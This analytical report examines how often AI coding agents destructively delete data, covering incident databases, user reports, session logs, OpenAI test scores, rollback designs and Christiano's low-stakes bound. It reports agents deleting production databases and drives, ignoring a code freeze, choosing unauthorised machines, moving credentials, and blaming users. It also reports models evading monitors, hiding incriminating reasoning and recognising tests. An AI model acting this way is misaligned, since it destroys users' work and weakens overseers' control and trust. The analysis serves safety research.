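The same phrase appears in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, another machine-written description. It says the agent deleted all the backups but doesn't mention that Railway later restored the data. The AI Incident Database's file on PocketOS includes Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which says the newest recoverable snapshot was three months old. That was true of the copies PocketOS controlled, and the reporter wrote before Railway's recovery,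 but the article on file has not been updated.

The Antigravity entries are closer to what happened. The AI Incident Database reports only that, by the user's account, recovery largely failed. The machine-written text in the OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* again calls the loss irreversible and omits that most of the files were also on another drive. It describes the agent as "bypassing safeguards" but doesn't mention that the user was running Turbo mode.

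Neither database appears to have corrected any of these descriptions. The word "irreversible" appears in the entries' summaries, and there is no separate recovery field that someone would have to fill in later. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits of incident databases for misreporting and misclassification. An audit that asked the affected users what they recovered would have caught most of these errors.

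### Why quiet restorations go unrecorded

Cases missing from an incident database matter more than mistakes in its entries. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a case is recorded only if someone detects the harm, recognises it as an AI failure, keeps a record and tells others about it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

If an agent drops a table at a small company and an engineer restores it from a log in ten minutes, she may write down what happened, but she has no reason to tell a journalist. A founder whose company lost its customer records might post an angry account that evening, as Jer Crane did about PocketOS. Mengesha and colleagues expect incident collections to be most likely to include acute, dramatic and novel harms to vocal English-speaking victims.

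If permanent losses become public much more often than restorations, they can make up most of the cases in a database even when most deleted data is restored. Suppose agents cause 1,000 mistaken deletions, and people fully restore the data in 900 cases and permanently lose some of it in the other 100. If 1% of the restorations and 20% of the permanent losses become public, a database of the public cases would contain 9 restorations and 20 permanent losses. Permanent losses would then be about 69% of the cases in the database, but only 10% of all the mistaken deletions. These figures are invented, and no one knows the real ones.

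The descriptions of PocketOS and Gemini CLI point to an error that adds to this one, since in some of the recorded "permanent losses" the data was recovered after the first headlines.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that both databases depend on public reports or voluntary submissions. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media to the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those submitted come from English-language outlets. The number of articles attached to an incident also doesn't reliably measure how much attention it received.

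Counting entries can also understate the number of deletions. When events share the same causes, harms and AI system, the AI Incident Database groups them as "variants" of the first reported case. If ten more Antigravity users lost a drive to the same mistake, the editors could list them all under the existing incident.

Reporting laws are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires certain companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, apply to a handful of leading AI developers and cover security breaches, loss of control and catastrophic harm, so a car rental company's missing bookings would probably not qualify.

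Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. If reports of deletions doubled in a year, agents might have become more destructive, twice as many people might have used them, or journalists might have become more interested.

### What users report as bugs

Programmers also report failures on the public issue trackers of the tools they use. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from 13 projects, including Claude Code. Three language models screened the issues for safety failures by vote, which left 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547.

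In 134 of the 547 incidents, or 24.5%, the agent carried out what Al Hasan and Biswas call a destructive operation. Users reported data loss in 170, or 31.1%. This number can be larger because agents can also lose data in other ways, such as by corrupting a file. The most common failure, in 221 incidents, was breaking an explicit constraint or instruction. These groups overlap because an incident could have several labels.

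Al Hasan and Biswas recorded each incident's type, apparent causes, severity and consequences, but not whether the user later got the data back. Their data therefore cannot show how many deletions were unrecoverable, even though they define a destructive operation as one that permanently deletes data, code or system files without authorisation. They gave 150 incidents the highest severity score, reserved for "immediate, irreversible harm". Their examples of that score include an agent that wasted $2,400 on an oversized cloud database, where no data disappeared, and one that deleted 3,421 lines of working code, which Git could restore if the user had committed them.

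They also tried to separate failures of the model from failures of the surrounding program, which bears on the choice between the two explanations. They attributed nine of 15 sampled incidents to the model and six to the program around it. They call this preliminary, because public issues rarely include a full record of what the agent did. Some of their evidence about causes comes from agents' own explanations. In one issue, an agent wrote that it had tried to blame the user for code it had broken. This explanation deserves little trust, like the Replit agent's statement that it panicked.

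The 547 incidents can't give a failure rate, as Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge, because people don't usually open an issue when a session goes well. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports the same limit for its GitHub data, which shows where failures are visible but not how often they occur.

### What session logs record

Collections of full session logs include uneventful sessions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied logs that developers had made public, covering 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. A language model, GPT-5.4, searched each session for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. After a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, 16,118 episodes remained.

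In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. The agent did damage that was easy to reverse in 1,361 episodes and hard to reverse in 11, or 0.07%. In one of those 11, the agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work. The 11 also included cases that weren't deletions, in which the agent finalised a release without confirmation or downgraded important software packages.

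Al Hasan and Biswas rated almost 60% of their incidents as high or critical in severity. The difference between the two studies comes mostly from how the cases were found. Developers open an issue when something has gone badly wrong, while logs also include cases where an agent only misunderstood a request.

The figure of 11 is uncertain, though. When two experts labelled a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4 matched their agreed severity label only 64% of the time, and the experts had at first agreed with each other in 71% of cases. If the model mislabelled just one in 1,000 of the episodes it classed as involving only lost effort or trust, those episodes would include about 15 cases that were more serious. The method also misses cases where a developer restores a file from Git without mentioning it. And "easily reversed" is a judgement based on the conversation, since in more than 90% of all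 episodes the log doesn't show the outcome.

Damage seems to have been harder to undo when it occurred outside the project. Five of the 11 serious episodes affected systems outside the project, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed ones. Eleven cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the environment explanation, in which an agent does more lasting harm when it has wider access.

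### Irreversible actions in ordinary use

Only a company that runs a model can see most of what agents do with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (requests by the model to use a tool) from customers who use Claude through its API. Claude read each call, along with the conversation before it and the customer's standing instructions, and estimated how risky the call was and how closely people supervised it.

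About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. These are shares of all calls, so they don't show how many of the irreversible actions had a safeguard.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Judged irreversible or hard to reverse | Who judged |
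|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 failures reported by users | 150 (27%) | Researchers |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes in which developers objected | 11 (0.07%) | GPT-5.4 |
| Anthropic | 998,481 tool calls | About 8,000 (0.8%) | Claude |

Anthropic's share is higher than Tang and colleagues' partly because it includes actions that went as planned. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which can't be undone but usually does no harm.

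Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's labels and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. They therefore treat the figures for human oversight as upper limits. Privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the customers' data themselves. Claude also couldn't tell real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security exercises.

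Because irreversible actions are so rare, even a low error rate could greatly distort their count. If Claude had misclassified one in 200 reversible actions, about 5,000 of the 8,000 actions it called irreversible would be mistakes.

It is also hard to judge whether deleted data is recoverable, because a command's text doesn't show which copies exist and the conversation may not mention backups. A model reading PocketOS's `volumeDelete` request would probably have called it irreversible, although Railway held a copy. The same model might have missed `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds harmless but emptied a production database in July 2026.

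Anthropic also measured how often people use the confirmation step in Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Stepping in can work for a bad edit, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

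### A small share at high volume

A share of 0.8% sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of actions. The following estimate mixes measured and assumed figures:

1. Tang and colleagues cite a collection of 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session.
2. Assume that people run one million agent sessions a day. That makes 59 million tool calls.
3. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, about 472,000 of those actions would be irreversible.
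4. Assume that one irreversible action in 10,000 is a mistaken deletion. Agents would then cause about 47 a day, or some 17,000 a year.
5. Assume that people fully recover the data in 90% of cases. About 1,700 deletions a year would still cause some permanent loss. If they fully recovered it in only half, the number would be about 8,600.

The assumptions in steps 2, 4 and 5 are only for illustration. The two measured figures come from different groups of users, and only about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering. For a sense of scale, Anthropic sampled about 400,000 Claude Code sessions for another study, from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

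Even if 17,000 is ten times too high, agents would make more mistaken deletions in a year than the total number of incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2026. Mistaken deletions could therefore be very rare per action but still happen often, with almost none of them recorded.

### The share that people recovered

No source reports how often people fully recovered their data after an agent deleted it. The databases don't track cases to the end, the two academic studies didn't record recovery, and Anthropic saw individual actions but not what happened afterward. The recoveries at Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club can't be used to estimate that rate, because all three became public through well-connected users or unusually detailed accounts.

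Hosting companies are in the best position to find out which deleted data was recovered. Railway, for example, knows which volumes its customers deleted and which ones its staff restored, though it may not know whether a person or an agent sent the deletion request. Researchers could also contact the users behind the 170 reports of data loss that Al Hasan and Biswas found and ask what they got back. Their answers would replace a guess in step 5 with a measurement, though only for people who had complained in public.

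## Controlled tests of models and of undo systems

Reported cases and session logs can't show how much of the harm comes from the model, because both the model and its surroundings differ from case to case. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database and Antigravity's emptied Tassos's drive, but they worked on different data, with different tools and safeguards. These two cases don't show whether either agent would have done the same in the other's place.

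Experiments can test models and undo systems separately. OpenAI gives several models the same tasks and measures how often each destroys someone else's work. Designers of undo systems keep the model the same and change what happens to its commands.

### A coding task with someone else's edits in it

With each major model, OpenAI publishes a system card, which reports its safety tests. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) was the first to include a test of destructive actions. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the company was concerned that an agent might carry out simple requests, such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch", with dangerous commands. For example, `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks, and `git clean -xfd` deletes files that Git doesn't track, so version control can't restore the work they remove.

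In the test, the agent gets a normal coding task in a workspace where OpenAI has planted changes and data that represent the user's own work. The agent fails if it overwrites or reverts them. For example, while repairing a login page, it might find that someone has since changed `settings.py`. To pass, it must work around the change rather than restore the old version. The score appears to be the share of runs in which the agent preserves the planted work.

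By default, Codex runs in a sandbox that blocks network access and limits edits to the current workspace. The test covers the files inside the workspace, which the sandbox does not protect.

### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. It responded with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A practice session worked roughly like this:

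1. The model starts on a coding task.
2. A simulated user makes edits that conflict with the model's work.
3. The model carries on with the task.
4. If it hasn't reverted the simulated user's edits by the end, it receives a reward.

A model that did nothing would earn this reward every time, so OpenAI presumably also rewarded finishing tasks. OpenAI doesn't describe how it balanced the two rewards.

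OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex in the same way, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company repeated the training and added a prompt to the Codex program so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

### Scores from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.6

The later scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, *GPT-5.5 System Card* and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (all 2026). The two columns on the right show results from a separate test of whether an agent can undo its own work without touching the user's.

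| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Own work reverted perfectly | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (0.88 when retested) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
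| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | Not reported | Not reported |

Models improved substantially up to April 2026. GPT-5-Codex destroyed planted work in about 34% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 10%. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi welcomed that model's rise to 88% in avoiding destructive actions but pointed out that it still failed in the other 12%.

Training may not explain the largest single increase, from 0.76 to 0.88, because GPT-5.3-Codex also had the new prompt. OpenAI later confirmed that it had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts of this kind, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. The flagship GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 in the same round. OpenAI describes Sol's score as slightly lower, but Sol failed in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5.

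The missing prompt or a change in the model could explain that rise. Running both models with and without the prompt would separate these explanations. The rise could also be due to chance, because OpenAI gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error with these scores. With 200 runs per model, for instance, a gap of five percentage points would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance.

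An agent can also score well on avoidance by doing very little, so in the GPT-5.6 card OpenAI reported how often each model completed the task correctly without overwriting anything. GPT-5.5 and Sol both did this in 44% of runs, and the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did it in 37% and 32%. Sol matched GPT-5.5 despite overwriting the user's work slightly more often, because it correctly completed about 53% of the runs in which it spared that work, compared with half for GPT-5.5.

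### Undoing only its own work

When a user asks an agent to undo an hour of failed attempts, the agent should remove its own changes and keep any edits the user made during that hour. OpenAI says destructive actions can be particularly common in such clean-ups. Several of the reported deletions also began as clean-ups, including those of the cache on Tassos's drive, the old packages in LovesWorkin's repository and the duplicate servers at DataTalks.Club.

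GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions more often than GPT-5.2-Codex in the test of ordinary tasks, but did worse in the test where it had to clean up after itself. There it preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases, down from 18%, and reverted its own work perfectly in 1%, down from 9%. A request to undo changes gives the model a reason to delete, and its tendency to leave unfamiliar edits alone during ordinary work evidently didn't carry over to cleanup.

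OpenAI then trained its agents on this situation too, again with simulated user edits. In test cases that OpenAI had chosen to be difficult, GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved the user's work 53% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 57% of the time. Perfect reversions rose more, from 18% to 52%. Training on a particular kind of mistake seems to make that mistake rarer, but the evidence that it prevents related mistakes is weak.

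### Replaying real sessions with another model

OpenAI also compares models on coding work that its own staff have done. The method takes four steps:

1. OpenAI takes the beginning of a past session, up to a certain point.
2. The old model and the new one each continue from there.
3. A simulator, itself a language model, answers their commands with plausible output. It can consult the code as it stood at the time and the record of the original session. A deletion in the replay therefore destroys nothing.
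4. A monitor, which is also a language model, rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

Both models start with the same request, history and files, so a difference between their ratings should come mainly from the models.

The comparison depends on how realistic the simulator is. OpenAI checked the simulator for GPT-5.5 by asking a judge model to pick the real session out of a pair, and the judge was right 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a different judge mistook the replay for the real session in 42% of pairs, so the replays were a little easier to spot.

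Level 3 on the monitor's scale means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 both reached level 3 in 0.01% of replays. But GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 Thinking to treat existing work as its own, which OpenAI had trained it to avoid. It also more often ignored limits on which code it could change and acted when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of the overall increase in misbehaviour was in less serious cases.

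In July 2026 OpenAI reported that Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though it described the absolute rate as low. It suspects that this is partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings. Prompts that urge the model to keep going can make the problem worse. More generally, OpenAI traces misbehaviour by its coding agents to eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively, treating as allowed anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden.

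OpenAI runs the same kind of monitor on real use inside the company. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It stopped the programs running there and removed working copies of code by force. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost. An account with rights to only the three named machines would have blocked this.

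In another case, a job couldn't read its files in the cloud, so Sol searched hidden stores of saved credentials, copied some to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but hadn't authorised it to find and move credentials. PocketOS's agent did much the same when it met a login problem, but then used the token it found to delete something.

The monitor probably misses some cases. OpenAI tested the version it used for GPT-5.5 on 21 real transcripts that people had rated at level 3, and the monitor caught 97.6% of them over repeated trials. It caught 69% of 63 borderline transcripts. When OpenAI removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor gave level 3 to fewer than half of the cases it had previously rated that high. It could therefore under-count a new way of destroying data until someone adds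 a description of it to the instructions.

### GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's next flagship model, Astra, received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in replays of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. In realistic tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, which OpenAI defines to include data loss and excessive access.

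Astra is also less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. In July the company judged misbehaviour in replays by reading the model's reasoning. If it used the same method for Astra, flags may have declined partly because the monitor misses more misbehaviour. But the deletion of a folder still appears in the agent's commands, so this problem should affect judgements about intent more than the count of deletions.

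*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls fewer attempts at misbehaviour combined with a better ability to hide it "exactly the scary combination". It also says that Sol was much worse than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models on prompt injections (hidden instructions that outsiders plant in what an agent reads) and destructive actions. This comparison groups the two problems together and includes no number, so it is weak evidence about deletions alone.

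On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also listed evaluation awareness as a limitation, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as stronger than Sol in that respect. The reports suggest that a gain in one model may not last into the next, and that a company that relies on its agent staying within scope has to test it again after every upgrade. They don't establish that GPT-6.1 Astra was more destructive,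 because a model can exceed its scope without deleting anything.

### Checking the result instead of the command

*GoEX* (2024) proposes moving the user's check from before an action runs to afterwards. Under its "post-facto LLM validation", a user looks at what the action has done and then keeps it or rolls it back. The `prisma migrate diff` command looked harmless before it ran, but anyone who checked the tables afterwards could see that they were empty.

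The paper proposes a runtime, also called GoEX, which is a program that carries out a model's actions. The runtime combines an undo function with damage confinement, which limits how much an action can affect. The paper's stated aim is to formalise a vision and set out open research questions. It supports the case for such a design but doesn't establish how many losses the design would prevent in practice.

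Databases have long had a similar mechanism, the transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. A runtime can treat an agent's work in the same way:

1. **Checkpoint.** The runtime records the current state of the data.
2. **Act.** The agent runs its commands on a provisional version, which other users don't see.
3. **Check.** A person, an automated test or a fixed rule compares the provisional version with the checkpoint. One rule might reject any change that removes more than 1% of a table's rows.
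4. **Commit or roll back.** If the result passes, the runtime makes the provisional version the real one. Otherwise it discards the provisional version, and the data stays as it was at the checkpoint.

Until a PostgreSQL transaction commits, a rollback can undo even a `DROP TABLE`, restoring all the rows without a backup. Other users of the table have to wait until the transaction ends, so on a busy system any check before the commit must be quick. Giving the agent a branch of the database, as Replit's checkpoints do for previews, avoids the wait. But the live data keeps changing while the agent works, and someone then has to combine the two versions.

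For files, a runtime can put an empty layer on top of the real folder. Programs use it like an ordinary folder, but their changes go into the layer. If an agent deletes a file, the layer only adds a marker that hides the original, and discarding the layer makes the file visible again. If Antigravity had run its commands with such a layer over Tassos's D: drive, he could have undone the deletion without recovery software.

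Layers and branches store only what changes, which makes frequent checkpoints practical. Copying a large database in full before every command would be far too slow. Even a one-second checkpoint before each command would add about a minute to a session with 59 tool calls.

### Where a rollback stops working

The runtime can roll back only the commands that pass through it. An agent with the database password can open its own connection, where PostgreSQL by default commits each command immediately. So the runtime has to keep the password from the agent and pass on the agent's commands. It also has to cover every system the agent can reach. PocketOS's agent sent its request straight to Railway, so a transaction in PocketOS's own database would not have helped.

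The check must also detect the damage. A rule that counts rows will miss an agent overwriting every customer's telephone number, because the number of rows stays the same. Once the runtime has committed such a change, the owner needs a backup. A plain point-in-time restore also undoes other people's later work, whereas rolling back a transaction undoes only the changes made within it.

Some effects leave the system, such as a payment or a message to a customer. A runtime can't roll these back, but it may be able to offset them with a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment or a new reservation for a cancelled one. Before each step, the runtime records how to compensate for it and saves any information it will need, such as the old value of a setting, which may no longer exist afterwards. If the task fails, the runtime carries out the compensating actions in reverse order. For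 example, an agent that created a customer's account and then charged the customer must refund the charge before it deletes the account, because the refund is made to that account.

Compensation doesn't restore the earlier situation. After a refund, the bank statement shows two transactions instead of none, and the customer may have been short of money in between. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if the payment company is offline, so the runtime has to be able to retry without paying the refund twice. For a published password or a deleted file with no copy, there may be no compensating action.

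### A restored table and 40 emails

Suppose a car rental company asks an agent to remove old test tables from its database and notify customers whose bookings were cancelled.

1. At 15:00 the runtime starts a transaction in the database.
2. At 15:01 the agent drops the table `bookings`, which it mistakes for a test table. The table holds 5,000 rows.
3. At 15:02 the agent compares the next day's calendar with the database. It finds no bookings for 40 customers and emails them that their cars are no longer reserved.
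4. At 15:03 an automatic check finds that `bookings` is missing. The runtime rolls the transaction back, and all 5,000 rows return.

The rollback returned the database to its 15:00 state, but it can't recall the emails that told 40 customers something false. The company can send a correction, although some customers may already have booked a car elsewhere. If the agent recorded the recipients in the same transaction, the rollback erased that record too, and the company may not know whom to write to. It therefore has to keep the log of outgoing emails somewhere the rollback doesn't affect.

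A better runtime would have queued the emails and sent them only after the transaction committed, so the rollback would have discarded them along with the deletion. Railway's 48-hour delay protects volumes in a similar way. A runtime can't delay a step if the agent needs its result to continue, such as a customer's reply, but it could limit the damage. If the agent had needed a person's approval to send more than five emails, five customers would have received false news instead of 40.

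### Fewer deletions or smaller losses

Training a model changes how often it runs a destructive command. A rollback leaves that number alone and reduces what people lose each time. OpenAI's scores allow a rough comparison, if one assumes that a rollback would rescue the work in 95% of failed runs:

| Model | Destructive runs per 1,000 | Losses without a rollback | Losses with a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
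| GPT-5-Codex | 340 | 340 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 5 |

On these figures, the older model with rollback would lose less work than GPT-5.5 without it, and using GPT-5.5 with rollback would reduce losses most. The result depends heavily on the assumption that rollbacks rescue 95% of the work. If they rescued only half, the older model would lose 170 runs' worth, more than GPT-5.5 would without rollback.

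The table also relies on the two protections working independently, which they may not. Better training might mostly eliminate crude errors that a rollback would have caught anyway, and leave the subtle ones that pass the check. Once people trust the undo function, they might also let an agent run destructive commands more often. That could still be acceptable, because confirmation steps have drawbacks too. OpenAI counts needless requests for permission as a form of task avoidance, and an agent whose mistakes are easy to undo has less reason to ask.

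OpenAI doesn't report scores for its destructive-action test with and without a rollback system, so its system cards don't provide a measurement to replace the assumed 95%. An experiment could provide one by running two models on the same tasks, each with and without rollback. Researchers would record the destructive commands, the data still missing after recovery, the tasks completed correctly and the extra time in each case. They could then compare how often the two models issue destructive commands and how much less data is lost with rollback.

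### How close the tests come to the reported cases

OpenAI's test most resembles the losses of uncommitted code that developers report from ordinary sessions. The test plants its edits in the workspace, where the agent can read them. In many of the worst cases, including Tassos's and Grigorev's, the agent never looked at what it destroyed. An agent could learn to respect every edit it notices and still destroy data it hasn't looked at.

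The test also provides little evidence about whether models obey prohibitions. The user's work in it is "implicit", OpenAI's word in describing the related training, so the agent has to work out for itself what to protect. This resembles cases in which an agent deletes more than it was asked to. But Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and a model's score for preserving edits that the user didn't mention doesn't measure how reliably it would have obeyed him.

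Agents also fail these tests far more often than they should be expected to fail in ordinary use. OpenAI deliberately plants the conflicting edits in every run, while most real sessions contain no such edits to destroy. The replays are a better guide to frequency, but they cover OpenAI's own employees, whose systems and habits differ from those of a photographer building his first app. OpenAI warns that its replays don't directly measure safety outside the company.

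Users can also turn off a product's default protections. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a user named Shumer shared a screenshot of the coding agent running `rm -rf`. He acknowledged that he had been using full-access mode, in which the agent runs directly on the computer. A sandboxed test can show how often a model writes such a command, but the damage on Shumer's computer also depended on his use of full-access mode.

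A test closer to the reported cases would give an agent a copy of a company's systems and a written instruction to change nothing. The production database would look much like the staging one, and an unrelated file would contain a token. Researchers could vary the model, the permissions and the backups separately, then check which data they could still restore.

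## Whether stakes come from the environment or from intent

A better model destroys data less often, and a good backup limits the cost when it does. Some commentators on the reported deletions put nearly all the weight on backups and permissions. *An AI Agent Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds*, a newsletter article on PocketOS, insists that the agent "didn't go rogue" and that enforcement outside the model would have stopped it. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

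1. The agents meant no harm.
2. Similar mistakes had very different outcomes.
3. The outcomes differed because of what each agent could reach and which copies survived.
4. So the environment set the stakes, and the agents' intent did not.

### Testing the premises

The agents probably meant no harm, though the evidence is indirect. Their confessions are weak evidence of what they intended, but their commands were recognisable attempts at a task, and none of the reports describes an agent looking for backups to destroy.

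If intent was the same in every case, it can't explain why Lemkin kept his data and Tassos lost some of his. But the cases also can't show what would happen if intent changed, just as a drug trial that gives every patient the same dose can't measure the effect of the dose.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested the claim about reach and surviving copies more directly than the reported cases can. In the first part of the experiment, a script made typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting too many rows, in four database systems. Without a backup, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and system permanently destroyed protected rows, but none did with the minimum backup that each system's makers document. A script has no intent, so the difference must come from the environment. The conditions favoured the backups, though, because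 nobody made any legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake.

In the second part, four small language models worked on tasks with hidden hazards in nine database systems. With default settings, permanent losses ranged from none in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra to 15.5% of trials on SQLite. By model, they ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database.

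The best evidence for the environment explanation comes from Cassandra. Agents destroyed protected rows there in 62 trials, and all of these losses were recoverable because Cassandra by default takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. Kaya and colleagues added the test of recoverability after seeing their first results, and ran it seconds after the mistakes.

The models in this experiment were much weaker than those in the reported cases, and the researchers make a database tool. In more than half of the trials with a permanent loss (215 of 392), the agent destroyed only a backup copy of a table whose original survived. Still, some models caused several times as many losses as others with the same permissions and the same copies, which is a problem for the conclusion that the environment "set the stakes." That conclusion can hold only if "stakes" means how bad one mistake can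 be, rather than how much harm occurs.

### Christiano's definition of low stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, formally defined low stakes in 2021 in a way that makes this distinction. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses his definition to argue that an AI company could safely deploy a research agent. The definition concerns an AI that makes T decisions in a row while its developers keep retraining it on the results.

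Suppose a company's customer table is worth $1 million, and restoring it from a backup costs $20,000 in staff time and lost business.

- U[t](y) is the expected value of everything that follows if the AI produces output y at step t and then behaves as its owners want at every later step. If y is a command that drops the customer table, and a backup exists, U[t](y) is $20,000 lower than for a harmless query, because good behaviour afterwards includes restoring the table. Without a backup, it is $1 million lower.
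- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is an upper limit on how much U[t] can differ between any two outputs at the same step. If dropping the table is the worst thing the agent can do, ρ is $20,000 with a backup it can't reach and $1 million without one.
- k is the latency, the number of steps before the developers can use a model trained on a given decision. If each session counts as one decision, the agent runs 100 sessions a day and retraining takes ten days, k is 1,000.

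The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model, one that always did what its owners wanted, would achieve. The O allows for a constant factor. The gap grows with the square root of T, the number of decisions, so 100 times as many decisions make the gap only ten times as large and reduce the average loss per decision to a tenth.

This goal is useful only if ρk, the total damage the AI could do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake. In the example, ρk is $20 million even with the backup. A company worth $10 million would not be in a low-stakes situation, because an agent that dropped the table in every session could ruin it before retraining took effect.

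In practice, someone would switch the agent off after a deletion or two. A company that uses another firm's model usually can't retrain it, but it can stop the agent or take away its access, which serves the same purpose much faster. It could also have the agent work on a branch of the database. If discarding a bad branch costs $10, ρk is only $10,000.

Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for simple models whose training problem is convex. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so researchers have reasons to expect the formula to hold for a language model but haven't proved it. The formula also assumes that the training rewards exactly the right behaviour.

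### The worst command available

ρ doesn't depend on how an agent tends to behave. Whether the agent would drop the customer table in one session out of ten or one in a billion, the command is available, so ρ has to include the loss. A better model would cause the loss less often, but ρ would still be $1 million.

Splitting the destruction between two commands doesn't reduce ρ much either. While the customer table exists, deleting its backup costs little, because a well-behaved agent would make a new one. Once the table is gone, deleting the backup costs $980,000. If the agent can reach that state, the bound has to cover the second deletion too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses an incident in which deleting the backup after the database "required no additional capability".

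Reported losses therefore give only a lower bound on the stakes. PocketOS got all its data back, but its agent held a token for the whole Railway account and could have deleted anything else there. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents worked without approval prompts and could reach production databases. Two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE` on production systems. Both tables were temporary, and developers had just created them and planned to rebuild them, so no one lost anything and the organisation recorded no security incident. The same setup would have let an agent drop a customer table. This is a single anonymous example, so it doesn't show how common such setups are.

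### Why a low average isn't enough

To estimate what deletions will cost, an owner needs the probability of each loss as well as its size. Suppose an agent mistakenly deletes the customer table in one in 10,000 sessions. Each deletion costs $20,000 if the company recovers the data and $1 million if it doesn't. At a recovery rate of 50%, the average deletion costs $510,000, or $51 per session. The last column assumes 20,000 sessions.

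| Situation | Mistaken deletions | Recovered | Expected loss per session | Chance of a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $51.00 | 63% |
| Better model | 1 in 20,000 | 50% | $25.50 | 39% |
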